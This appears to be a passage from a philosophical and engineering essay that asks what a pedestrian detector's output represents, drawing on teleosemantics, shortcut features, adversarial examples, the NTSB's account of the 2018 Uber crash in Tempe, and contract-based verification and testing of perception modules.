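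Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, treats each candidate content as a separate standard that the state can meet or fail to meet. On this view, PED at the bus shelter was correct as a report of a human figure and incorrect as a report of a person. If the flag goes up for someone crouching under a large umbrella, the results are reversed. Most philosophers think truth is all or nothing, but Bergman replies that being correct in this sense may not be the same as being true.

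A verifier could handle this by scoring each output against every candidate and reporting all the scores. Only the score for pedestrians would count towards the safety requirement, so this approach helps only if "pedestrian" is among the candidates that the detector's history supports. Bergman's analogy with frogs also offers less reassurance about detectors. Flies and small dark things kept occurring together throughout the frog's evolution, so it rarely mattered which of them the state represented. It may matter more for a detector, because a car may be driven outside the detector's training conditions from the day someone buys it.

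### When every training pedestrian stands on a pavement

Suppose every pedestrian in the training images stood upright on a pavement, and no other upright shape appeared on a pavement. Let one feature, *x*₁, respond to people in any position with a strength of 1. Let another, *x*₂, respond to upright shapes on pavements with a strength of 3, since networks pick up edges and backgrounds easily. Both weights start at zero, and each update adds *η*(*y* − *s*)*x*ᵢ to *w*ᵢ, as before.

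Since *x*₂ is always three times *x*₁, *w*₂ is always three times *w*₁, and *x*₂ contributes nine times as much to the result. Suppose training ends with *w*₁ = 0.8, *w*₂ = 2.4 and a constant of −5, which is added before the sum becomes a score:

| Image | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing on a pavement | 0.8 + 7.2 − 5 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Person crouching in the road | 0.8 − 5 = −4.2 | 0.01 |
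| Parking meter on a pavement | 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 | 0.90 |

On the training images, which are all labeled correctly, this detector is indistinguishable from one that responds only to people. Every update that strengthened its response to people also strengthened its response to upright shapes, so the argument that training confers functions equally supports taking the detector to represent people or upright shapes.

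*x*₂ is a shortcut feature, a property that predicts the labels in the training data but is not the property they name. The standard example comes from a 2018 study by Beery and colleagues. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) summarises the study as showing that models that had learned to recognise cows in pastures could fail on cows on beaches. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) reports that Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2018 that detectors fail when someone transplants an object into an unusual scene.

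Current detectors still have this weakness. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, placed objects from ordinary photographs on new backgrounds with nothing else to detect. Across five detectors, the number of missed objects rose by 90–227%, while false alarms fell by 33–61%. In most cases the detectors failed to propose any box for the missed object, rather than proposing one with a low score, so lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects.

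A result from Zlotnikov and colleagues counts against reading the output "cow" as "cow in a field". They measured how strongly each type of object goes with each type of scene, on a scale from −1 to 1. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden. If the outputs were about objects in their usual settings, the detectors should have done best in the most typical scenes, but they did best where object and scene occur together about as often as chance would predict. The pattern also appeared in unaltered photographs, where the least typical fifth of cases had 29% to 66% more misses than the middle fifth, and the most typical fifth had 8% to 23% more. The researchers suggest that detectors become tuned to a narrow range of lighting, scale and position in familiar scenes. The background therefore looks more like evidence the detectors rely on too heavily than part of what their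 outputs mean.

The property that helps a pedestrian detector can be part of the person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested detectors trained on the CityPersons images. When something hid joints in the lower body, the miss rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 for joints in the head. People waiting to cross often stand with their legs together, and the detectors missed people in that pose more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent. "Striding figure" fits these results better than "person", but the results show what the detectors respond to most readily, and a detector can have the function of detecting people even if it performs that function badly.

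### Patterns that people cannot see

Engineers looking for shortcuts can think of pavements and legs, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that networks also use patterns that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* examines adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these errors occur because the network has learned something real about the images, whereas many researchers had blamed quirks of the network.

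They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With the label *y* equal to 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

It is *robust* if it remains useful even when an attacker makes the worst small change *δ* to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second helps with ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can make the feature count against the correct label. Standard training doesn't distinguish such features from those that meet both conditions, because it rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label.

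To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their normal labels.

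| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the network scored 43.7%. If all the dogs in the training pictures were labelled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like to us would call every normal dog a cat and get nearly everything wrong. Because this network did much better than that, it must have learned from the invisible alterations, and the same patterns must occur in normal pictures of cats.

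A pedestrian detector may therefore have been selected for responding to a faint texture that accompanies people in camera images. No annotator had that texture in mind, and an engineer who searches the training set for other things the detector might represent won't find it.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this explains only some adversarial examples. The researchers trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. If an altered image also changes these networks' combined answer, the alteration probably involves a pattern in the data. If it fools only the original network, they call it an "adversarial bug". Very small alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data. Bugs were also easier to undo. After the slight crops, flips, rotations and colour changes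 used in training were applied, about 86% of images built to fool only one network went back to their original class, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the false one.

Teleosemantics treats a response to a pattern in the data differently from a bug. The response helped to lower the loss, so training may have selected for it. A bug never helped to lower it, so there is no reason to count the bug as part of what PED is for, even if it accidentally raises the flag.

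In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain adversarial examples differently. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. This is called superposition, and an attacker can exploit it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier account. Training a network to resist attacks removes non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those features.

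### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can predict pedestrians without being a real property of them. It may instead be an artefact, which is something between signal and noise. For example, we can tell from a lens flare in a photograph where the light source was and how bright it was, but the flare was produced by light interacting with the lens and was not in the scene. Buckner suggests that some of the patterns behind adversarial errors may similarly be artefacts of how networks process images.

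Buckner describes cycling a route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no other visual migraines there, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

A pedestrian detector could depend on something similar. Suppose the car's camera compresses its video and leaves blocky smears around moving legs. The smears help predict where annotators drew boxes, so training preserves a feature that responds to them. The detector works well until the supplier changes the compression software. On Neander's account, the feature could still represent moving legs, since it responded to legs by responding to the smears. But an engineer needs to know about the smears to predict when the detector will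 fail.

We can't identify artefacts just by noting that people don't see them. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that we miss. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on our purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and compression smears might be the signal for software that monitors the camera.

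Buckner recommends finding out how each kind of artefact arises, and suggests two tests. One is to check whether the same pattern appears under different methods, and the other is to intervene. For example, medicine that stopped the aura would change nothing in the forest. Crawford and colleagues' method is a limited version of the first test because their networks share a design and a set of images. Networks trained on images from the same camera could all learn the same smears, so a different camera or a radar would be a better check.

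This also affects how a theorist can exclude contrived contents. The frog's history fits "an insect before some future date, or a pellet after it" as well as it fits "an insect". Bergman suggests ruling out such contents by counting only natural similarities between past and present cases, while Artiga regards the puzzle as a general one that theories of content needn't solve. Buckner points out that similarities seem natural to us partly because evolution shaped our perception, and a network has no such past. So for a detector, "natural" can't just mean "obvious to people". A theorist can still say that people form a real kind, with many properties that occur together for a reason, and that a group made up of people before 2030 and parking meters afterwards does not.

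### What could break the tie

Adding counterexamples to the training set changes the history directly. If the detector above is shown a person crouching in the road, labelled as a pedestrian, its score is 0.01, so the update raises *w*₁ by 0.99*η* and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. If it is shown a parking meter on a pavement, labelled as background, the update lowers *w*₂ by 2.7*η* and leaves *w*₁ unchanged. Unlike the earlier updates, these favour "person" over "upright shape on a pavement".

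A few such images among hundreds of thousands would be a weak reason to say that the detector is for finding people. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one detector with about 9% more images, in which they had moved, resized or rotated objects or changed the background. The detector then missed 8.9% to 21.1% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of change, so it still missed most of what it had missed before. A counterexample also distinguishes only between candidate meanings that differ for that image. The *CityPersons* team kept posters and mannequins out of its background examples, so adding crouching people, however many, can't decide between "person" and "human figure".

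Release tests can matter more than their size suggests because they determine which version the manufacturer copies. Suppose two versions both score 96% on ordinary test images, but one finds people in the road and the other responds to shapes on pavements. A team that picks one by coin toss has not selected for either ability. But if it tests both on people in the road and keeps the one that finds them, that success helps explain why every copy exists, even if the training images never separated people from shapes on pavements. An average score can hide the difference, so it is better to score groups of cases separately, including those where the shortcut and the label disagree, and judge each version by its worst group.

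The planner's needs can settle some ties without any new images. For example, the presence of an upright shape on a pavement has never been what made braking useful. But a cause-based theorist can't use this reason directly, and it doesn't separate "person" from "obstacle" if the planner brakes for both. The table shows how each kind of fact could favour "person" over its rivals.

| Rival content | Counterexamples in training | Release tests | Planner's needs |
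|---|---|---|---|
| Upright shape on a pavement | Yes, with people in the road | Yes, with people in the road | Yes |
| Human figure, including posters | Yes, if posters count as background | Yes, if posters count as errors | Yes, if braking for posters is useless |
| Pattern of light at the lens | No, because every image is one | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Pattern that people cannot see | Only if engineers can remove or reverse it | Only if they can remove or reverse it | Yes |
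| Solid obstacle | Yes, with deer and bins | Yes, with deer and bins | Only if the planner treats people differently |

Engineers cannot test every rival hypothesis about what a detector represents. Suppose a delivery robot with a head, arms and legs walks into the road and the detector raises its PED flag. If no such robots appeared in the training images, the release tests or the planner's past operation, the detector's history fits "person" and "walking figure" equally well. Artiga's account favours "person" if being a person explains the other properties that made braking work, and Bergman would say that the flag is correct in one respect and incorrect in another. The designers can settle what later versions represent by deciding how to label robots and testing for them, but that decision cannot explain why the detector in this car exists, because the detector was already there when they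 made it.

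## When a misdetection is a misrepresentation

An output is a misdetection if it fails the engineers' scoring rule, and a misrepresentation if its content is false. The argument that a false alarm is a misrepresentation has three premises:

1. PED has the function of indicating pedestrians, or of getting the car to brake for them.
2. A state with that function has the content that a pedestrian is ahead.
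3. No pedestrian was ahead when PED went up.

It follows that PED was false. Whether PED has the function depends on the detector's history, and anyone at the bus shelter can check whether a pedestrian was there. The step from function to content is the most open to dispute. A critic can agree that the detector is for finding pedestrians but hold that a narrower function, such as responding to human shapes, fixes the content of its flag.

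No scoring rule appears in the argument, so an output can be a misdetection without being false. Benchmarks usually accept a box only if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Suppose a pedestrian is half a metre wide and the detector's box is the right size but 20 centimetres too far left. The boxes share 60% of one box's area and together cover 140% of it, so the ratio is 0.43, which is too low. The script records a false alarm and a miss, because no accepted box covers the person. But PED is true, because there is a pedestrian ahead, and only the reported position is slightly off. The reverse can happen under the *CityPersons* rule, which ignores detections on posters. If PED means "pedestrian", the flag at the bus shelter was false, but it would not count as an error under that rule.

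### Damage, fog and unfamiliar objects

Suppose for now that PED means that a pedestrian is ahead. A stone cracks the camera's lens, and the crack smears the light of a street lamp into a tall, pale shape, so the module raises PED on an empty road. The module is defective, but the flag is false because no pedestrian is ahead. A minute later, the same cracked camera might raise PED for a real person, and then the flag would be true.

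A sound detector may raise the PED flag for a signpost in fog. The flag has content there, and is false, even if fog is not among the detector's Normal conditions. Normal conditions explain how an item performed its function in the past, and don't limit when it has that function. A heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood after the blood has drained away. Even so, an engineer might reasonably blame whoever let the car drive itself in fog.

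Novelty doesn't stop a misdetection from being a misrepresentation either. Suppose the detector raises PED for one of the inflatable figures that wave outside car showrooms, and no training image contained one. The figure is not a person, so the flag is false. If the detector's history never settled whether PED means "person" or "human shape", however, then it is also unsettled whether the flag is false. Equally, if someone crosses the road in a horse costume and the detector raises PED, the flag is true, even though no annotator labelled a pedestrian who looked like that.

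### What a lowered flag means

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the PED flag stays unset. This is a misrepresentation only if an unset flag has content of its own, which depends on how the planner uses it.

Suppose one planner keeps its speed whenever the PED flag is down. This achieves its purpose, getting along the street without hitting anyone, only if nobody is in the path. By Papineau's schema, the lowered flag therefore means that nobody is in the path, and it is false when the detector misses someone. A second planner never drives faster than radar shows to be safe, and uses PED only to start braking earlier. A lowered flag doesn't prompt it to do anything that would succeed only if nobody were in the path. The lowered flag therefore has no content for this planner, and when the detector misses someone, it fails to report a person but doesn't report anything false.

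Animal signals fit the second pattern better. When no beaver splashes its tail, the others carry on, but no beaver produced the silence for them to use. A detector does produce its 0. It outputs a 0 or a 1 for every image, and training lowered its scores for empty roads as well as raising them for people. On Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a representation always belongs to a set whose members correspond to states of the world by a single rule. We can easily see 0 and 1 as such a set.

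A lowered flag is different from no report. If the detector's software crashes, a badly designed planner may keep reading the last 0 it received and act as if the road were empty. Engineers can prevent this by having the detector regularly signal that it is running. The planner can then respond differently to "no pedestrian" and "no report".

Even a running detector has no information about a person hidden behind a parked van. According to Millikan's reply about the lorry behind the car, the lowered flag can therefore mean only that nobody is in view. A planner that keeps its speed past the van is relying on there being nobody behind it, which is more than the flag means.

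The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2026 report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two fatal crashes in which it matters what the absence of a detection means. Ford cars using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Such systems steer and control speed, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road for hazards. According to CarPro, investigators found that the system could not detect stationary vehicles consistently, and that in one of the crashes it did not recognise a stopped vehicle. In San Antonio the other car was stopped in the middle lane at night, and Newsday reports that a driver who avoided it told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working.

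If the speed control carries on as it would on an empty road whenever the system detects nothing, then on a use-based theory the system's silence means "clear" to the speed control. Ford could say that the silence never meant that the road was clear, because the driver was supposed to look, but that is a fair account only of what it should have meant to the driver. The same silence could therefore be false for the software and have no content for the driver.

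Calling the output false does not settle who was at fault. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. It listed the driver's speeding and the poor integration of Ford's speed management with its automation as contributing factors.

### Nine right out of ninety-nine

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 frames of video from a quiet road:

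| | Pedestrian ahead | No pedestrian ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PED up | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| PED down | 1 | 9,900 | 9,901 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector detected 9 of the 10 pedestrians, so its recall is 90%. But only 9 of the 99 flags it raised were correct, so its precision is about 9%. It might seem perverse to say that PED means "pedestrian" when the detector usually raises it with no pedestrian present.

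The low precision is partly due to how rarely pedestrians appear on this road. The detector raised the flag in 90 of the 9,990 frames without a pedestrian, or 0.9%. If its error rates stayed the same on a shopping street with a pedestrian in half of the frames, 10,000 frames would yield 4,500 correct flags and about 45 false ones, for a precision of 99%.

Papineau's discussion of the vervet monkeys' eagle alarm explains why a use-based theory gives PED the same content in both places. A needless call only makes the monkeys look up, whereas ignoring a real eagle may get one of them killed, so they do better to call on very slight evidence. Papineau argues that a function is always a beneficial effect, and looking up at a cloud has no benefit, so being false is not the alarm's function even if most calls are false. The monkeys have the alarm because of the few calls that came when an eagle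 was there.

The same reasoning applies to PED. If the 90 false alarms came from shadows and reflections, braking for them did no good, and the 9 correct flags are the reason for connecting the detector to the brakes. Those 9 outweigh the false alarms as long as failing to brake for a pedestrian is more than ten times as bad as braking for nothing. So on the use-based account, the content is still "pedestrian", and 90 of the 99 flags are false.

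Such a detector may still be unacceptable. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames last less than 17 minutes, so the false alarms would come about every 11 seconds on average. Engineers would probably make the planner wait for further evidence before braking hard, which reduces the false alarms but delays the response when the flag is true.

### Errors that turn out well

An error can also have a good result. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off because it believes there is water in a stream. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and quenches its thirst. The belief was still false, and it did not do its own job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Suppose the detector raises the PED flag for the poster at the bus shelter, the car brakes, and a child the camera could not see runs out from behind the shelter. The braking saves the child,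 but the flag was still false. An engineer who counted only collisions would record this as a success for the detector.

Some falsehoods are useful more regularly. Suppose the engineers enlarge every box by 10% to make the car more cautious. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall who is 20 metres away fills a box 170 pixels high. The enlarged box is 187 pixels high, so the rule 1.7*f*/*b* gives a distance of 18.2 metres. Because the readings are too low, a car that needs 18.75 metres to stop, and brakes when the reading falls to that figure, will brake when the person is really 20.6 metres away and stop with nearly two metres to spare.

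This looks like a counterexample to teleosemantics, since the reading seems to do its job by being false. Papineau discusses a similar case about people, though he doesn't claim it is real. In his example, most people overestimate their social standing, and this has a biological purpose because it stops them from withdrawing and makes them more enterprising. He answers that the belief has two functions, much as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling. It boosts enterprise, which requires it to be false, and it guides people towards what they want, which requires it to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they wrongly believe they have high status won't win the money. Papineau holds that the belief's content depends on its guiding function.

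The distance reading could have two functions in the same way, one of guiding the car by the real distance and one of providing a margin. Other uses of the reading show why the real distance matters. A component that matches camera reports with radar echoes might take a pedestrian reported at 18.2 metres and an echo at 20 metres for two different objects. The margin also disappears if the planner estimates the time until a collision by dividing the reading by the rate at which it is falling. Enlarging the box reduces both numbers in the same proportion, so at 20 metres and 15 m/s the estimate is 1.33 seconds whether or not the box is enlarged.

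But an enlarged box is not necessarily false. If the planner treats the box as an area to keep out of, the box means that the person is somewhere inside it, which can be true of a large box as well as a tight one. Similarly, if engineers designed the planner to expect distances that are 9% too short and correct for them, a reading of 18.2 corresponds to a person at 20 metres, and on Millikan's theory that is what it means. Papineau's two functions are needed only when a component treats the number as the true distance and the engineers rely on the number being wrong.

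### A healthy detector in an unhelpful street

A theory can avoid counting most of these as errors by giving PED a less demanding content. Buckner compares *modest* contents, which stay close to what a creature can tell apart, with *ambitious* ones, which go beyond it. If an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would doubt their theory rather than say that the electron had made a mistake. But when someone takes a wax apple for a real one, we say that the person was wrong and still think that the concept is about apples. This is a mistake if the concept has the ambitious content "apple", but not if it has the modest content "apple-looking".

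Neander's theory tends to give signals modest contents. A vet would find nothing wrong with a frog that had just snapped at a flying speck of mud, and Neander holds that the frog has not misrepresented anything, because its signal means "small, dark, moving thing". Papineau thinks she reached this view by mistakenly assuming that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unfavourable.

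One can accept the assumption and still reject the conclusion. Roloff's coffee machine fails to make coffee when it is empty, although it isn't broken, and a healthy frog's signal could likewise be false. Neander's own theory also allows some errors by healthy systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory seems to imply that a perception of red is false when a contrast illusion produces it, even if nothing is wrong with the person's eyes.

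Her requirement that a state's content be something its producer responds to is a better argument for modest contents. Even with modest contents, damage can cause clear errors. A frog with an injured thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are not small, dark and moving in the right way.

For a pedestrian detector, the modest content would be something like "human shape ahead". The table compares the two readings.

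| What happens | Is the module defective? | False if PED means "pedestrian"? | False if PED means "human shape"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cracked lens smears a street lamp and PED goes up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PED goes up for a signpost in fog | No | Yes | Yes |
| PED goes up for a life-size poster | No | Yes | No |
| PED goes up for an inflatable figure | No | Yes | No |
| The lens is cracked, but PED goes up for a person | Yes | No | No |

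Which reading Neander's theory supports depends on what the detector can tell apart, which an engineer can measure. If life-size photographs get the same scores as people, the detector never responded to the difference, and the flag at the bus shelter was true. But suppose the engineers trained it with posters labeled as background, so that people typically score 0.95 and posters 0.3. Training then selected it for responding to people rather than to posters, so an occasional poster that scores 0.6 and raises the flag is a misrepresentation even on her theory, an error that, oddly, the worse detector cannot make.

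On the modest reading, the module's output means only that a person-like pattern is present, so the engineer was right to blame whoever connected the brakes to it. This reading moves the error to the planner, which treats every human shape as a person, but it doesn't make the car any safer.

### Errors that a detector could correct

Dretske's account has trouble with the 99 flags. His strict definition requires perfect correlation. If engineers recruited PED because of those frames, its content under this definition is "a pedestrian, or one of the things that raised the other 90 flags", and none of the 99 flags was false.

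As Buckner explains, the strict version counts a state as an error only when it occurs outside the environment in which learning recruited it. So the flag at the bus shelter was true if posters caused some of the 90 false alarms, but false if the test road had no posters. Engineers could then ensure in advance that no flag counts as an error by testing the detector on every object that fools it and connecting it to the brakes despite the false alarms.

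A looser standard would accept weaker correlations, but it would then support a less specific content than "pedestrian". Suppose that 80 of the 99 flags were for upright objects about as tall as a person, including the 9 people. Given PED, the probability of such an object is 0.81, about nine times the probability of a pedestrian. Only a determinate function could justify choosing "pedestrian" over "upright object" as the content. Buckner quotes Dretske's own remark that, without a determinate function, we can always clear a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

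On Buckner's alternative, a *forward-looking* theory, a state represents whatever error-correction would most likely lead it to track better in its environment, if it changes at all. In his example, a three-year-old sees her first tiger and calls it a big kitty. She has never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't make her word mean "cat" and exclude tigers. But she will probably learn to tell them apart once she discovers the mistake, so Buckner thinks her concept is already about cats.

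The learner has to detect the errors itself. A creature that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence that something was wrong and can give more weight to quacking next time. If frogs really cannot learn from such evidence, they get no ambitious contents on this theory. Buckner cites Fodor's observation that a frog is prepared to keep snapping at pellets forever, whereas people who mistake a shadow for a fly can recover.

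Like the frog, a detector whose weights no longer change cannot learn from its mistakes. If it flags the poster at the bus shelter this morning, it will do so every morning in the same light. Buckner holds that if a system cannot improve even when it has strong evidence of its mistakes, we should not assign it a content that goes beyond its best discriminations. PED would then mean at most something like "looks like a pedestrian", and the flag at the bus shelter would be true.

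The manufacturer does correct the detector. Cars send back images of needless braking, annotators label them, and the company retrains the network and distributes new weights, so the car and the company together learn from their errors. Buckner deliberately sets aside learning of this kind because his theory was meant to explain how a creature could have such contents without help, and here the person who supplies the correct answers already knows what they are about. A verifier doesn't need to explain that and can count the company's corrections, but then the company's labelling policy counts too. If the company tells annotators to ignore posters, it has no process that would lead PED to stop responding to them, so even with the updates the flag would be moving towards meaning "human shape".

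A module that corrected itself could have the ambitious content without annotators. Suppose it predicts how each pedestrian will look in the next few frames, detects that the woman in the winter coat on the poster never moves her legs or turns, and adjusts its weights overnight. On Buckner's theory, PED could mean "pedestrian" even while the module still brakes for posters. But the verifier wouldn't have tested the new weights, so the module best able to misrepresent something as a pedestrian would also be one of the hardest to approve.

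### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
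|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

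The system never classified her as a pedestrian, so by that standard it missed her for 5.6 seconds. But it did detect something, and whether each report was false depends on what the class meant.

The label "vehicle" was false on any reasonable reading. "Bicycle" is harder to judge, because she did have a bicycle with her. The NTSB's text calls this class "bicyclists", while its table has "bicycle". The software could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, which is the right response to someone riding with the traffic. On a use-based theory, the class therefore meant something like "cyclist riding along the road", which was false of a woman walking across it.

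"Other" was the class for unknown objects. The software assigned these objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. For the part of the software that predicted paths, "other" therefore meant "something that will stay where it is", which was false because she was walking. If the label had meant only that the object was unknown, it could hardly have been false. As with a lowered flag, the planner's response turned a lack of information into a definite claim.

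The software also discarded the record of where the object had been whenever its class changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design made no allowance for jaywalking, so even the right class might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crossing. It could predict the path of a pedestrian elsewhere from their speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

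At 3.9 seconds there was still time to stop. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 m/s. Under the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed

20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 m

plus some distance for the brakes to build up. By the time the software placed her fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within that limit. This last report was true in the respect that mattered for braking, since there was an obstacle in the way. But the software then held back from braking for a full second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to step in. She was looking at her phone for much of the approach, and the car was doing 39 mph when it hit the woman.

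The system recorded no sensor or software failures during the trip, so as far as its own records show, it was working as designed when it produced the false reports. The conditions were not especially difficult either. The road was dry and had street lighting, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

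Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its class changed, accounted for pedestrians who cross away from crossings, and braked without the one-second delay. According to the NTSB, when Uber ran the crash data through a later version with these and other changes, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Better classification contributed to this result, but all three of those changes affected how the software used a class after assigning it.

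## What a verifier can check

A verifier who has established that PED has the function of indicating pedestrians can say which outputs are errors, but still has to find out how common they are. On Millikan's theory an item can have a function that it rarely performs, so PED can have this function even if a pedestrian is unlikely to be there when the flag goes up. On the quiet road, only 9 of the 99 flags were true.

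The function also doesn't make "pedestrian" a property that software can compute from pixels. A camera could record the same image from a woman as from a good enough print of her. A network that receives only the image must give the same output both times, so if PED means "pedestrian", the network will be wrong about one of them. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that nobody can state mathematically that a classifier will classify pedestrians correctly, at least in a form that tools for verifying neural networks could analyse.

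A requirement can still relate the flag to the road instead of the image. The detector claim, for example, required PED to go up if a pedestrian is in the path, but it didn't specify where that has to hold or how often it may fail. The detector's history and the planner's needs help to specify both.

### A contract for PED

Engineers who verify a system one component at a time often write an assume-guarantee contract for each. The component has to deliver the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, both halves are formulas about how a scene unfolds over time. They can refer to the positions of objects as well as to a component's outputs, so a contract can mention a person in the road without defining one in pixels. A contract for PED might look like this, with invented figures:

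- Assumption: the street is lit, the lens is clean, the car is travelling at no more than 15 m/s, and a person in its path comes into view at least 30 metres away.
- Guarantee: PED goes up within *k* frames of the person coming into view, in all but a fraction *e* of such encounters.

The planner's needs determine *k*. At 15 m/s the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it has 11.25 metres, or 0.75 seconds, to spare after the person comes into view. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to build up, half a second remains for the detector. At ten frames a second, *k* is 5. The value of *e* depends on how much harm the designers will accept. If a car meets someone in its path once every 1,000 kilometres, and the designers will accept one missed person in 10 million kilometres, *e* is 1 in 10,000.

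The assumption comes from the detector's Normal conditions, the conditions in which earlier versions found people, which is why engineers kept those versions. If the car is meant to drive on unlit roads, where no version of the detector has worked, the assumption covers less than the planner requires, and the team has to keep the car off those roads or collect new images. By Papineau's schema, the planner's needs also determine whether the contract should be about people at all, because a planner that stops for deer and bins needs a flag for obstacles.

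A verifier can prove some parts of this contract, test others and look up the rest:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If PED is up by the fifth frame, the car stops in time | Proof, given how hard the car can brake |
| Under the assumption, PED is up by the fifth frame in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters | Testing |
| Engineers chose this detector for its results on lit streets with a clean lens | Record, in the training images and release tests |
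| "Person" includes scooter riders and excludes posters | Record, in the annotation guide and design documents |
| The street ahead meets the assumption | Testing while the car drives, but only in part, since it can measure the light but not what a van is hiding |

The loss, the labels, the release decision and the stated purpose sometimes conflict. A verifier who finds a conflict should report it before testing starts, because the conflict affects how to score the tests.

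Miao and colleagues use a similar idea, the perception contract, which is a map *M* from each state of the world *x* to the set of outputs the module may produce there. It must meet two conditions. The real module's outputs must always fall within *M*(*x*) over the chosen range of environments, and the whole car must stay safe whichever output in *M*(*x*) the module produces. When a person is 60 metres away, *M*(*x*) could include both a raised and a lowered flag, because the car has plenty of time. At 22.5 metres, where this car has to start braking, it could include only a raised one. An engineer can prove the second condition from the planner and the physics of the car, but the first is much harder to prove because it depends on how a camera and a trained network behave on real streets.

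The way *ScenicProver* scores a contract has a consequence that a verifier should watch for. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, so the probability of satisfying it is

1 − P(assumption) × P(guarantee fails | assumption)

If the assumption holds in only 1% of runs, a detector that never raises PED still satisfies the contract in at least 99% of runs. The probability of the guarantee given the assumption is more informative.

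### The cost of a low miss rate

Suppose the detector misses the person with probability *p* in each encounter, and that encounters are independent. The chance of no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flawless test therefore gives a 95% upper bound on *p* at the value for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. With one miss, it needs about 47,000. The detector also has to be considerably better than 1 in 10,000 to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1 person in 100,000 would still fail the zero-miss test about a quarter of the time.

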